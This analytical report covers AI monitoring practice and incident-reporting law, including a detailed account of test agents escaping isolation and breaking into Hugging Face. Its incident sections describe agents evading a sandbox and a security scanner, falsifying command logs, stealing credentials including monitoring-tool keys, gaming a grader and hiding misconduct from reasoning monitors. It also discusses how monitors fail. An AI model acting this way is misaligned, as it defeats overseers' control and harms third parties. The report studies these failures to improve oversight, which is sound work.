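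Developers respond by scoring accounts as well as messages. OpenAI combines automated detection with reviewers with expertise in biological threats, bans users who seek help with such threats, and looks for banned users who return. With Astra, OpenAI gives accounts it considers higher risk a stricter version of the model, which refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. It has also expanded the context its monitoring uses for these users.

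An invented example shows what an account score adds. Suppose that a weak warning sign appears in 2 percent of an ordinary biologist's messages, but in 6 percent of the messages of someone working towards a weapon. One sign makes the second explanation only three times as likely as before. If an account shows 18 signs in 300 messages, the likelihood ratio (the measure in Wald's test) is

3^18 × (0.94/0.98)^282 ≈ 3,000.

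If one user in a million is working towards a weapon, the chance that this account belongs to such a person is still only about 1 in 330. That justifies a careful review, but not an automatic report to the police. As with flags for self-harm, innocent signs can also come in clusters. For instance, a scientist who studies dangerous viruses may produce several.

OpenAI tested its account reviews with two days of traffic from its own testers, and reviewers found and banned every active tester. The test shows that the process works for people who ask for forbidden material intensively, but not how well it would detect someone who spread the same requests over three months.

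OpenAI considered the risk from gradual requests low, citing a test in which people without a biology background answered questions about two biological agents. Their average scores were 51 and 37 percent with ChatGPT agent, compared with 45 and 38 percent without it. But each quiz lasted only an hour and the study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it is weak evidence about what a determined person could collect over weeks.

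### Assessing again and stepping back

A model's abilities can change after release because the developer updates it or users find better ways to use it. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in using and fine-tuning a model. Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, relies instead on Risk Reports due every three to six months.

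OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets no fixed schedule for evaluations. It calls for a new one when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or when deployment conditions change so much that the earlier assessment no longer applies. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of retesting after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its 2025 revision mentioned only regular tests of the most powerful models, with extra tests for exceptional gains.

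None of the three frameworks specifies a test result or a period after which a developer may stop screening a deployed model. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might turn off the ASL-3 measures if it determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold, but it gave no deadline for deciding and no score that would settle the question. OpenAI still rates its models "High" in biology as a precaution, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent. It says further laboratory studies of how much the models help people might change the rating.

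Evidence that would justify screening less traffic is also becoming harder to get. Astra exceeded OpenAI's guideline score on three of four biology tests for the "High" level, but OpenAI believes that two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. If every new model exceeds the guideline score on a test, developers cannot use that test to show that any of them is safe to leave unscreened.

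Both companies give vetted organisations versions with fewer restrictions for legitimate research or defence. Anthropic continues to monitor these users and can turn the classifiers back on if it finds misuse. Relaxing safeguards in this way resembles a stand-down rule for individual accounts. It makes more sense than removing the screen for everyone, because a model keeps its dangerous ability even after a month without incidents.

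OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

### Who judges the threshold

Developers write these thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. OpenAI's leadership decided on Astra's safeguards after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. Critics objected to this arrangement well before Astra. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review posted the week after the product launched, complains that OpenAI doesn't explain how test scores translate into risk or which scores would worry it. The review also calls OpenAI's security standard vague and says outsiders can hardly check whether the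 company has met it.

OpenAI has since published more of its guideline scores, but some are based on little more than judgement. It set the scores for three new tests of the "Critical" level in biology using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting such scores is difficult.

Developers can also change the rules. In May 2025, around the release of Opus 4, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening its policy and pointed out that such policies were voluntary in the United States. A much larger change came with version 3 of the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its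 competitors.

Anthropic's defence is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge. If a company drops a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on its other commitments.

Developers have a better case for revising the tests themselves. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some unfinished versions of its model had inferred from a label in the test environment that exactly one answer was correct. A policy that fixed every test in advance would have kept this flawed test in use. Outside testers can also make a developer's judgement more reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven widely applicable ways around the safeguards in early versions of ChatGPT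 agent, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before release.

The three decisions also count in the developers' favour. Each company accepted extra costs before it had proof, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. But all three decisions ended with a release. A promise to screen traffic is easy to keep when screening adds 1 percent to computing costs, while a company that pauses indefinitely could lose its position in the market. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in 2026. The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports more confidence that developers will screen traffic when a threshold requires it than that they will stop when screening is not enough.

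## AI agents in 2026: incidents found late and the move to wider monitoring

AI developers also use agents internally to write code, do research and take tests before release. By March 2026, OpenAI was using an AI reviewer to monitor about 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents.

Monitoring was less complete outside coding. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors that read a model's written reasoning also covered many training runs of the company's most advanced models. They did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The 99.9 percent figure covers only coding, so it does not measure how much other agent activity went unexamined.

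### Judging a whole sequence of actions

OpenAI had already learned that checking agents' actions one at a time was not enough. Its July 20 account describes two failures of the long-running model whose internal use the company had paused.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The public rules of the exercise said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, which earlier models had given up trying to do, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method. In the other case, a security scanner blocked the model, which then changed its approach until the scanner no longer detected what it was doing. Each step could pass a check even though nobody would have approved the result.

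OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Relying on the user is quick and takes few resources, but it leaves the decision to the person waiting for the result.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it gave no counts. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The low rating makes sense if severity means damage done, but for early warning an operator should also count what the model attempted.

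OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It published this report on the day its security staff connected other agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents had been running without the new safeguards. In its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the safeguards off because the tests were meant to measure the most the models could do.

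That is a good reason to switch off safeguards that refuse or block, since they would lower the score, but not to go without a monitor that only alerts staff. Such a monitor would leave the score unchanged unless someone stopped the test.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could reach a shared internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and then to get online. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had begun misusing the server in the same way during training, two months earlier.

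The table gives the main events, with dates in UTC.

| What the agents did | Began | First noticed | Who noticed | Time to notice | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages through the server, in training | May 12 | Late May | An internal OpenAI team | About 2 weeks | August |
| Reached the internet through the server, in training | May 26 | Late May | The same team | Days at most | August |
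| Took administrator control of the server | June 26 | July 5 | OpenAI responders, after the server failed | 9 days | August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | Hugging Face | About 2 days | July 16 |
| Moved through OpenAI's own research systems | July 13 | July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | 6 days | August |

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and needed Hugging Face's help to do so. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

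On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that it had found one of OpenAI's server addresses in its own investigation. Neither company's records had been enough on their own to establish the connection.

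Hugging Face had an easier problem in one respect, because its staff were looking for activity that no outsider should have been doing, while OpenAI's staff were supervising agents whose task was to attack software. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face used language models to separate important security signals from routine ones, and detected the intrusion when the system correlated several signals. Its investigators then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries.

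A smaller incident took longer to become public. On May 26, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research workload found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI described the incident three months later, in its August 26 technical report, and says it has no evidence of a link to the July break-in.

Other developers found similar cases once they knew what could happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure, on July 30, covered three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the first of these tests took place at least three months before the public announcement.

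### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had three chances to act before July 11. The first came in late May, when the internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet without permission. The second was an alert on June 27 about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym. They found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and to move through the network, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

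The third came when the server failed on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although another team had observed it in May and the staff on call had come across it in June. Each group dealt with its own immediate problem. A shared register of boundary violations would have shown the July responders that they were handling the third violation in six weeks.

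The restart resembles the decisions to resume injection at Pohang and Preston New Road, where pumping had stopped but the fault was still easy to reactivate. OpenAI repaired the server, but the repair did not change what the research model had learned from being trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. A better condition for restarting would have included a test of whether the agents still tried to get out.

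Of the three warnings, the one in May gave the strongest reason to escalate. An agent that is supposed to be offline should never reach the internet, so a single connection is enough to trigger escalation, without a baseline or statistics. If OpenAI had stopped and investigated on May 26, it would have had 46 days before the break-in.

The June alert was harder to interpret because agents in a hacking test are expected to do things that look like hacking. Suppose such tests set off 200 scanning alerts a year and only one comes from an agent that has left its assigned target. Someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5 percent of the time. A trigger based on where the agent is acting would produce far fewer false alarms than one based on whether its behaviour looks hostile.

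This judgement benefits from hindsight, and OpenAI says the same of its own. Large training runs have many broken tools and misconfigured tasks, so an odd observation in May would have been one of many to look into. But violations of a network boundary should be rare enough to investigate every time. If they are too common for that, the boundary isn't working, which would also be a reason to stop.

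### Warning signs in the training runs

OpenAI later searched the records of one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as data sharing, had risen sharply. A trigger based on the total number of incidents would not have detected this increase. OpenAI could have set a trigger based on severity instead, as earthquake protocols do with magnitude.

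Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during training, especially when the tools an agent was supposed to use were missing or broken. Some of these attempts succeeded, and training rewarded them. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it broke into the location where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Monitoring during training could therefore warn about individual agents and also help stop such rewards early, which might prevent the behaviour from spreading to every later copy of the model.

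Two other signs were available before the July tests began. First, most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks, some of which may be impossible, made up 22 percent of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym but 93 percent of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Second, agents that did more reasoning on their task were more likely to join the board.

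The amount of work an agent has put into a task without success is a form of cumulative exposure that is easy to count. An operator could examine every agent more closely once it passes a set amount of effort on a task that no model has solved. OpenAI has instead concentrated on training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. This training addresses the cause, but an effort trigger would still be useful for agents that don't stop.

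### What the records contained

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the records. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

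The agents' written reasoning shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They had already worked out the answers it expected, but they assumed it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

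These records can be used to estimate how well random sampling would have worked. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tests at tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000 and OpenAI had examined 100 at random. In the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had found the board, the sample would have had a 78 percent chance of missing all of them. Four hours before the attack, when at least 533 had found it, that chance would have been only about 7 percent.

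So the behaviour was common enough for a modest sample to find, if someone took the sample at the right time. About 61 hours passed between the first message on the rebuilt server and the first theft of data from Hugging Face. A daily check would have fallen in that period at least twice, but a weekly check would have had only a 36 percent chance (61/168) of falling in it.

Even a daily check would have been too slow once the attack was under way. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. More than 90 percent of the agents already on the board took part. An attack can therefore gain agents much faster than staff can review alerts.

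METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each, though this included experiments as well as reading. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI. Monitoring only for contact between agents would need far less analysis.

The records also had gaps. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the board, partly because restarts of the agents' software environments had erased some of it. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the researchers had to reconstruct when individual actions happened. An operator that relies on continuous recording should store the log where agents can't alter it and timestamp every entry.

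Some of the entries were false because agents had worked out how to make the record show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

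METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. OpenAI set those dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says that any important removals are noted in the text. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The account of why three warnings failed to stop the tests therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### How far a model's reasoning can be trusted

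All the alerts OpenAI received about the agents came from staff observation, a server failure or tools that watch networks and accounts. None came from a monitor reading the agents' reasoning, even though the agents reasoned frankly. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A few others wrote that the activity was unethical and left the board.

OpenAI's current monitors would plausibly have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, as they did in its replay, because the agents wrote so openly. But OpenAI tuned its monitors for its review of the old records to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so they may do worse on a failure nobody has seen before.

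The agents may not stay this frank in their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to falsify their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so they have never been rewarded or penalised for what they write there. OpenAI now plans to train its models with more graders that judge how a model completed a task. If those graders also read the reasoning, training could teach models to leave out whatever the graders penalise.

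OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning, which is a more immediate reason for caution. If a monitor that reads this reasoning detects less misconduct, the model may have misbehaved less, or it may have stopped writing the misconduct down. An operator can only find out which by comparing the reasoning with evidence of what the model did.

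An agent's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer even when it is honest. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless description. The reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer partly excused the agent because other agents on the board had approved the change.

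The wording of a question can also change the result considerably. One automated search found that 20 percent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50 percent. A 30 percent threshold would have triggered an alert only under the looser criteria. Operators who set thresholds on what a model writes therefore have to specify the monitor's instructions along with the number, and check both again when they change either.

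OpenAI responds to these weaknesses by saying that monitoring is one of several layers of protection and that no single control should be trusted completely. This is right, but extra layers add much less protection when the same behaviour can defeat several of them.

On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials to disable anything. But an agent that can reach a monitor's controls may be able to defeat two layers of defense at once, so the monitor needs separate accounts and storage that agents cannot reach from their environment.

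### Pause unless someone can rule it out

OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on both a model's ability and its access to tools. The company now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. The research model behind the break-in was comparable in scale to Sol, so the rule would presumably have covered it.

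OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

The new rule reverses the default that applied in June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test and did not think they had one. They would instead need a reason to let it continue. The change matters most for ambiguous alerts, which are likely to be the majority when a new kind of failure first appears.

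The events of July 19 give a rough idea of the harm the rule could prevent. The security alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents had stolen further credentials and were using them to read the 956 secrets, and at 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, and in the first hours of July 20 staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the secrets were read.

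But staff can pause an activity only if they know which one is responsible. The alert on July 19 was about unusual account activity, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building tools to stop tests across the company by model, agent or type of test. These tools would also have helped with the clean-up. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, then found another version and shut it down on July 29.

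The rule will also produce unnecessary pauses, and OpenAI has not said how many it would accept. Suppose monitors send 20 severe pages a week and staff can clear 90 percent of them in time. Two activities a week would stop without proof that anything was wrong. A pause does little harm to a test that can start again the next day, but it is a major disruption to a training run that occupies thousands of chips. Staff deciding at three in the morning will be aware of that difference, so the rule has to protect people who pause an expensive run and turn out to be wrong.

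OpenAI is still writing the triggers that will define which behaviour counts as severe. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumventing another company's security. The observations from late May would have met the first two. The company also intends to specify who must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve resuming it. Nobody had settled these responsibilities clearly enough before July.

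### Stopping and starting again

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model on July 25 and paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models meant for release. It let other work resume case by case, once each project met new requirements for isolation, monitoring and review. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff carried out smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This was a better condition for restarting than a period without incidents, because it required evidence about the models themselves. However, OpenAI published no pass criteria for the smaller runs, and it restarted the large one on August 28.

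Anthropic also halted cybersecurity tests run by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Another incident followed OpenAI's restart within a month. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

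The agent's contact with a chatbot did far less harm than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet it led to a broader pause. By the reasoning that applied in May, the broader pause was right, because an agent had crossed a boundary it was not supposed to be able to cross and OpenAI acted before finding out how much damage the next one might do. OpenAI will end the pause only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. Unlike the 30-minute rule, this condition does not specify a test, a measurement or anyone outside the company who has to agree.

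## What the law requires: monitoring plans, triggers and reporting deadlines

OpenAI alone decides when its September pause ends. Legislators can impose conditions from outside, and several have begun to regulate how companies monitor AI systems and report failures. Their rules set precise deadlines for reporting serious harm but are much vaguer about how closely companies must watch for it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lets companies decide when periodic sampling is no longer enough.

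### A plan in proportion to the risk

Many of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone software, such as a tool that recommends employees for promotion, and parts of regulated products, such as insulin pumps. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it throughout its lifetime. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, including data from deployers (the organisations that use the system). It must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. It must also have a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation.

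Article 72 requires monitoring to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, but sets no frequency, threshold or maximum detection delay. A provider that reads a monthly sample of outputs and one that screens every output could both claim to comply. A regulator who disagreed would have to show that a monthly sample was too little for that particular system.

The EU had planned to narrow this choice. The original Article 72 required the European Commission to adopt a template for the plan, with a list of required elements, by February 2, 2026. Amendments passed in July 2026 require the Commission to publish guidance instead, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the guidance is due by September 2, 2027, and will include an optional template.

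### When the duties begin

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

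The date when monitoring and incident reporting become compulsory is less clear. The postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while the monitoring and reporting duties, Articles 72 and 73, are in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments don't change the dates of duties they don't specifically address. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since August 2, 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products.

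If that reading is right, some providers must already monitor whether their systems meet requirements that do not yet apply to them. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are also in the postponed part of the Act. A provider can report a death without those rules, but it can hardly test compliance with a standard that isn't in force. A cautious provider would prepare to meet the reporting deadlines now and have its whole monitoring plan working by the later dates.

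### What the Spanish regulator expects

A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), shows how one regulator interprets Article 72. The guide isn't legally binding and predates the Omnibus. It calls for providers to monitor both continuously and periodically, for different purposes.

Continuous monitoring is meant to catch sudden changes. Software tracks a set of indicators and alerts supervisors through several channels when an indicator leaves its normal range. AESIA also recommends that the alert system regularly confirm that all is well, so that supervisors notice if the confirmations stop and the system may have failed. In one of AESIA's examples, the AI in an insulin pump normally makes about 45 predictions a minute but suddenly makes 3,640. The supervisors receive an alert, trace the fault to a single device and arrange an on-site inspection.

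Periodic monitoring is meant to catch slow decline. Staff test the system's accuracy at intervals and keep the results. For example, three tests in a month might give 99.8, 99.6 and 99.2 percent, against a minimum of 98. Each result passes, so the decline is visible only when the results are compared. But the drop could also be due to chance. If each test covered 1,000 cases, the system made two, four and eight errors. Even if accuracy had not changed, ten errors across two such tests would split at least as unevenly as two and eight about 11 percent of the time.

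Some measurements have to be periodic because the outcomes they depend on take time to appear. A promotion system's error rate, for example, can't be monitored live, because a bad promotion shows only after the employee has spent some time in the new job. Employees the system wrongly passes over may never get the chance to show they could have done the job. AESIA suggests that human resources staff assess some employees by hand, as they did before the company had the system, so that the provider can compare the two sets of decisions. This check is useful, but it will miss any bias that the staff and the system share.

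AESIA gives no rule for moving from periodic to continuous monitoring, or back. The nearest equivalent is its advice that some indicators, such as one user logging in from 15 different places, should prompt a closer review. The provider chooses how often to perform each monitoring task, but must document that frequency and who is responsible.

The provider also sets the thresholds. AESIA requires a minimum and maximum for every indicator and offers sample values, which it labels as examples:

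- an error rate of up to 10 percent
- accuracy of at least 85 percent
- up to 100 failed logins a day
- no unauthorised changes to files, since even one is serious

If a provider copied these values, a system with 88 percent accuracy would pass the accuracy test but fail the error rate test, because its error rate would be 12 percent. Elsewhere, AESIA gives the insulin pump an expected range of 90 to 180 predictions a minute, so the pump in the earlier example would have set off an alarm at its normal rate of 45.

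The guide's example of discrimination has a more serious weakness. The promotion system raises an alert because the ethnic mix of the employees it assesses has moved away from the historical average. The team investigates and finds that the system learned from old data to favour some groups over others. But that bias would have been there from the first day, before the mix changed, so the alert led the team to it only by luck. To find this kind of fault reliably, the provider would need a trigger based on the gap between groups' promotion rates instead of on change over time.

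### Two, ten or fifteen days

Article 73 has the firm numbers that Article 72 lacks. A provider must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the amended text, gives three deadlines, all counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

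- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law
- ten days if someone has died
- 15 days in other cases

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. A first report may be incomplete, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it. In an ordinary case, up to 22 days can therefore pass between the provider discovering the incident and the authority responding.

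The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule protects the evidence but need not delay an urgent repair, because the provider can send a short first report the same day.

The deadlines apply only after a provider becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to find one. The company behind the invented assistant checks a weekly sample of conversations, and on average about 550 harmful ones have occurred by the time it finds the first. If each one counted as a serious incident and the company then used its full 15 days, about 214 more would occur before it reported.

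A company that screens everything would find the first case almost at once and would have to report it before about 214 cases had occurred. Both companies would meet the deadline, but the one that watched less closely would have far fewer incidents to report, so its product would look safer in the official figures. Only the general duty in Article 72 gives a regulator grounds to object.

Companies often depend on complaints to learn of problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. People notice when a service stops working, but they are less likely to notice harm that is visible only when many cases are added up. *Open Problems* lists as unsettled both how to count harm spread over many people and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

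Article 73 is also narrower for products that already have reporting rules. For medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that companies report other incidents under the rules for their sector. The maker of an insulin pump that killed a patient would therefore follow the medical device rules instead of Article 73's ten-day limit. This means companies don't have to report the same event twice, but it also splits records of AI failures across several reporting systems.

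### General-purpose models

The EU has a separate Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Open Problems* draws on the code's safety and security chapter for several of its own guidelines. One is to record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, so that investigators can reconstruct what led to an incident. Another is to follow user reports, news coverage and research for evidence of incidents that the developer's monitors missed. These guidelines don't set a level at which a developer should start to watch more closely.

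The Commission has also published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve the most powerful of these models. According to *Open Problems*, it has entries for the dates when an incident began, when someone detected it and when it ended. The time between the first two dates is the detection delay, which would be nine days for the Hugging Face break-in. With enough reports, a regulator could compare companies and identify those that are slow to notice problems. But the Commission has not formally defined the dates, so companies could interpret both the start and the end of an incident differently. For example, an incident could end when engineers repair the system or when the harm stops.

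### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The EU defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, so the definition leaves out near misses. In May, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without harming anyone. This was the best early warning of the July break-in, but a reporting rule based on harm would not have covered it.

California's SB 53 goes somewhat further. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", as *Open Problems* sets out. Two require death or injury, one from the theft or alteration of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

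A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Whether the July break-in fits the fourth kind depends on the law's exact wording. Some of OpenAI's agents had tried out ways to falsify the record of their commands. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exception might not apply. OpenAI would still have to judge whether these attempts, which METR found only in small trials, materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury, however far the agents spread.

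New York's RAISE Act, which Mondaq reports will take effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. That threshold would have been easy to apply, but it resembles an earthquake protocol that stops work only at the magnitude the operator wants to avoid. Illinois' SB 315 instead requires annual audits from 2028. An audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but if a fault began at a random time, the next audit would be six months away on average.

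Some researchers want companies to report near misses and minor incidents as well. According to *Open Problems*, wider reporting would strengthen oversight of harms that look trivial one at a time but are severe in total, though it would also give companies and authorities more work, especially if officials have to read every report. A regulator could reduce that burden by requiring full reports only for serious harm and a monthly count for everything else.

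### Buying AI for the US government

Government agencies can also set monitoring terms when they buy AI. Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers how federal agencies buy AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how much practical help the memorandum and the Defense Department's own rules give.

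They applied the steps for planning a software purchase to an invented program, an AI system that combines data from several sensors and recommends targets. At each step they judged whether staff could tell from the rules what to do, and compared the result with that for ordinary flight-planning software. The rules gave explicit guidance on testing the AI system but only partial guidance on the other four concerns, which included looking after it once it was in use.

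M-25-22 does let agencies write continued testing and monitoring into a contract, keep their own test data that resembles real conditions, and require each new version to meet a performance standard before deployment. But Lugo and Davis found that it provides "no baseline" for recognising that incoming data has shifted, and no threshold for retraining the model. Staff may therefore approve a substantially changed model as a routine update, or rely on the contractor to define what counts as a decline. The flight-planning software needs no such threshold because its logic changes only when someone edits it.

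One analyst made all these judgements, and the program was hypothetical, so the study shows a gap in the documents rather than failures in practice. The study lists M-25-22 but not M-25-21, a separate memorandum, so the finding does not extend to M-25-21.

The table compares the rules by what triggers them and what they say about the closeness of monitoring.

| Rule | Triggered by harm already done | Triggered by risk alone | How closely to watch |
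|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | No, the duty is constant | No, the duty is constant | In proportion to the risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, with 2, 10 or 15 days to report | Not by near misses | Not specified |
| California, SB 53 (incident reporting) | Yes, with 15 days to report | Yes, by some deception of the developer; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not part of the incident definition |
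| New York, RAISE Act (incident definition) | Yes, as in California | Yes, as in California | Not part of the incident definition |
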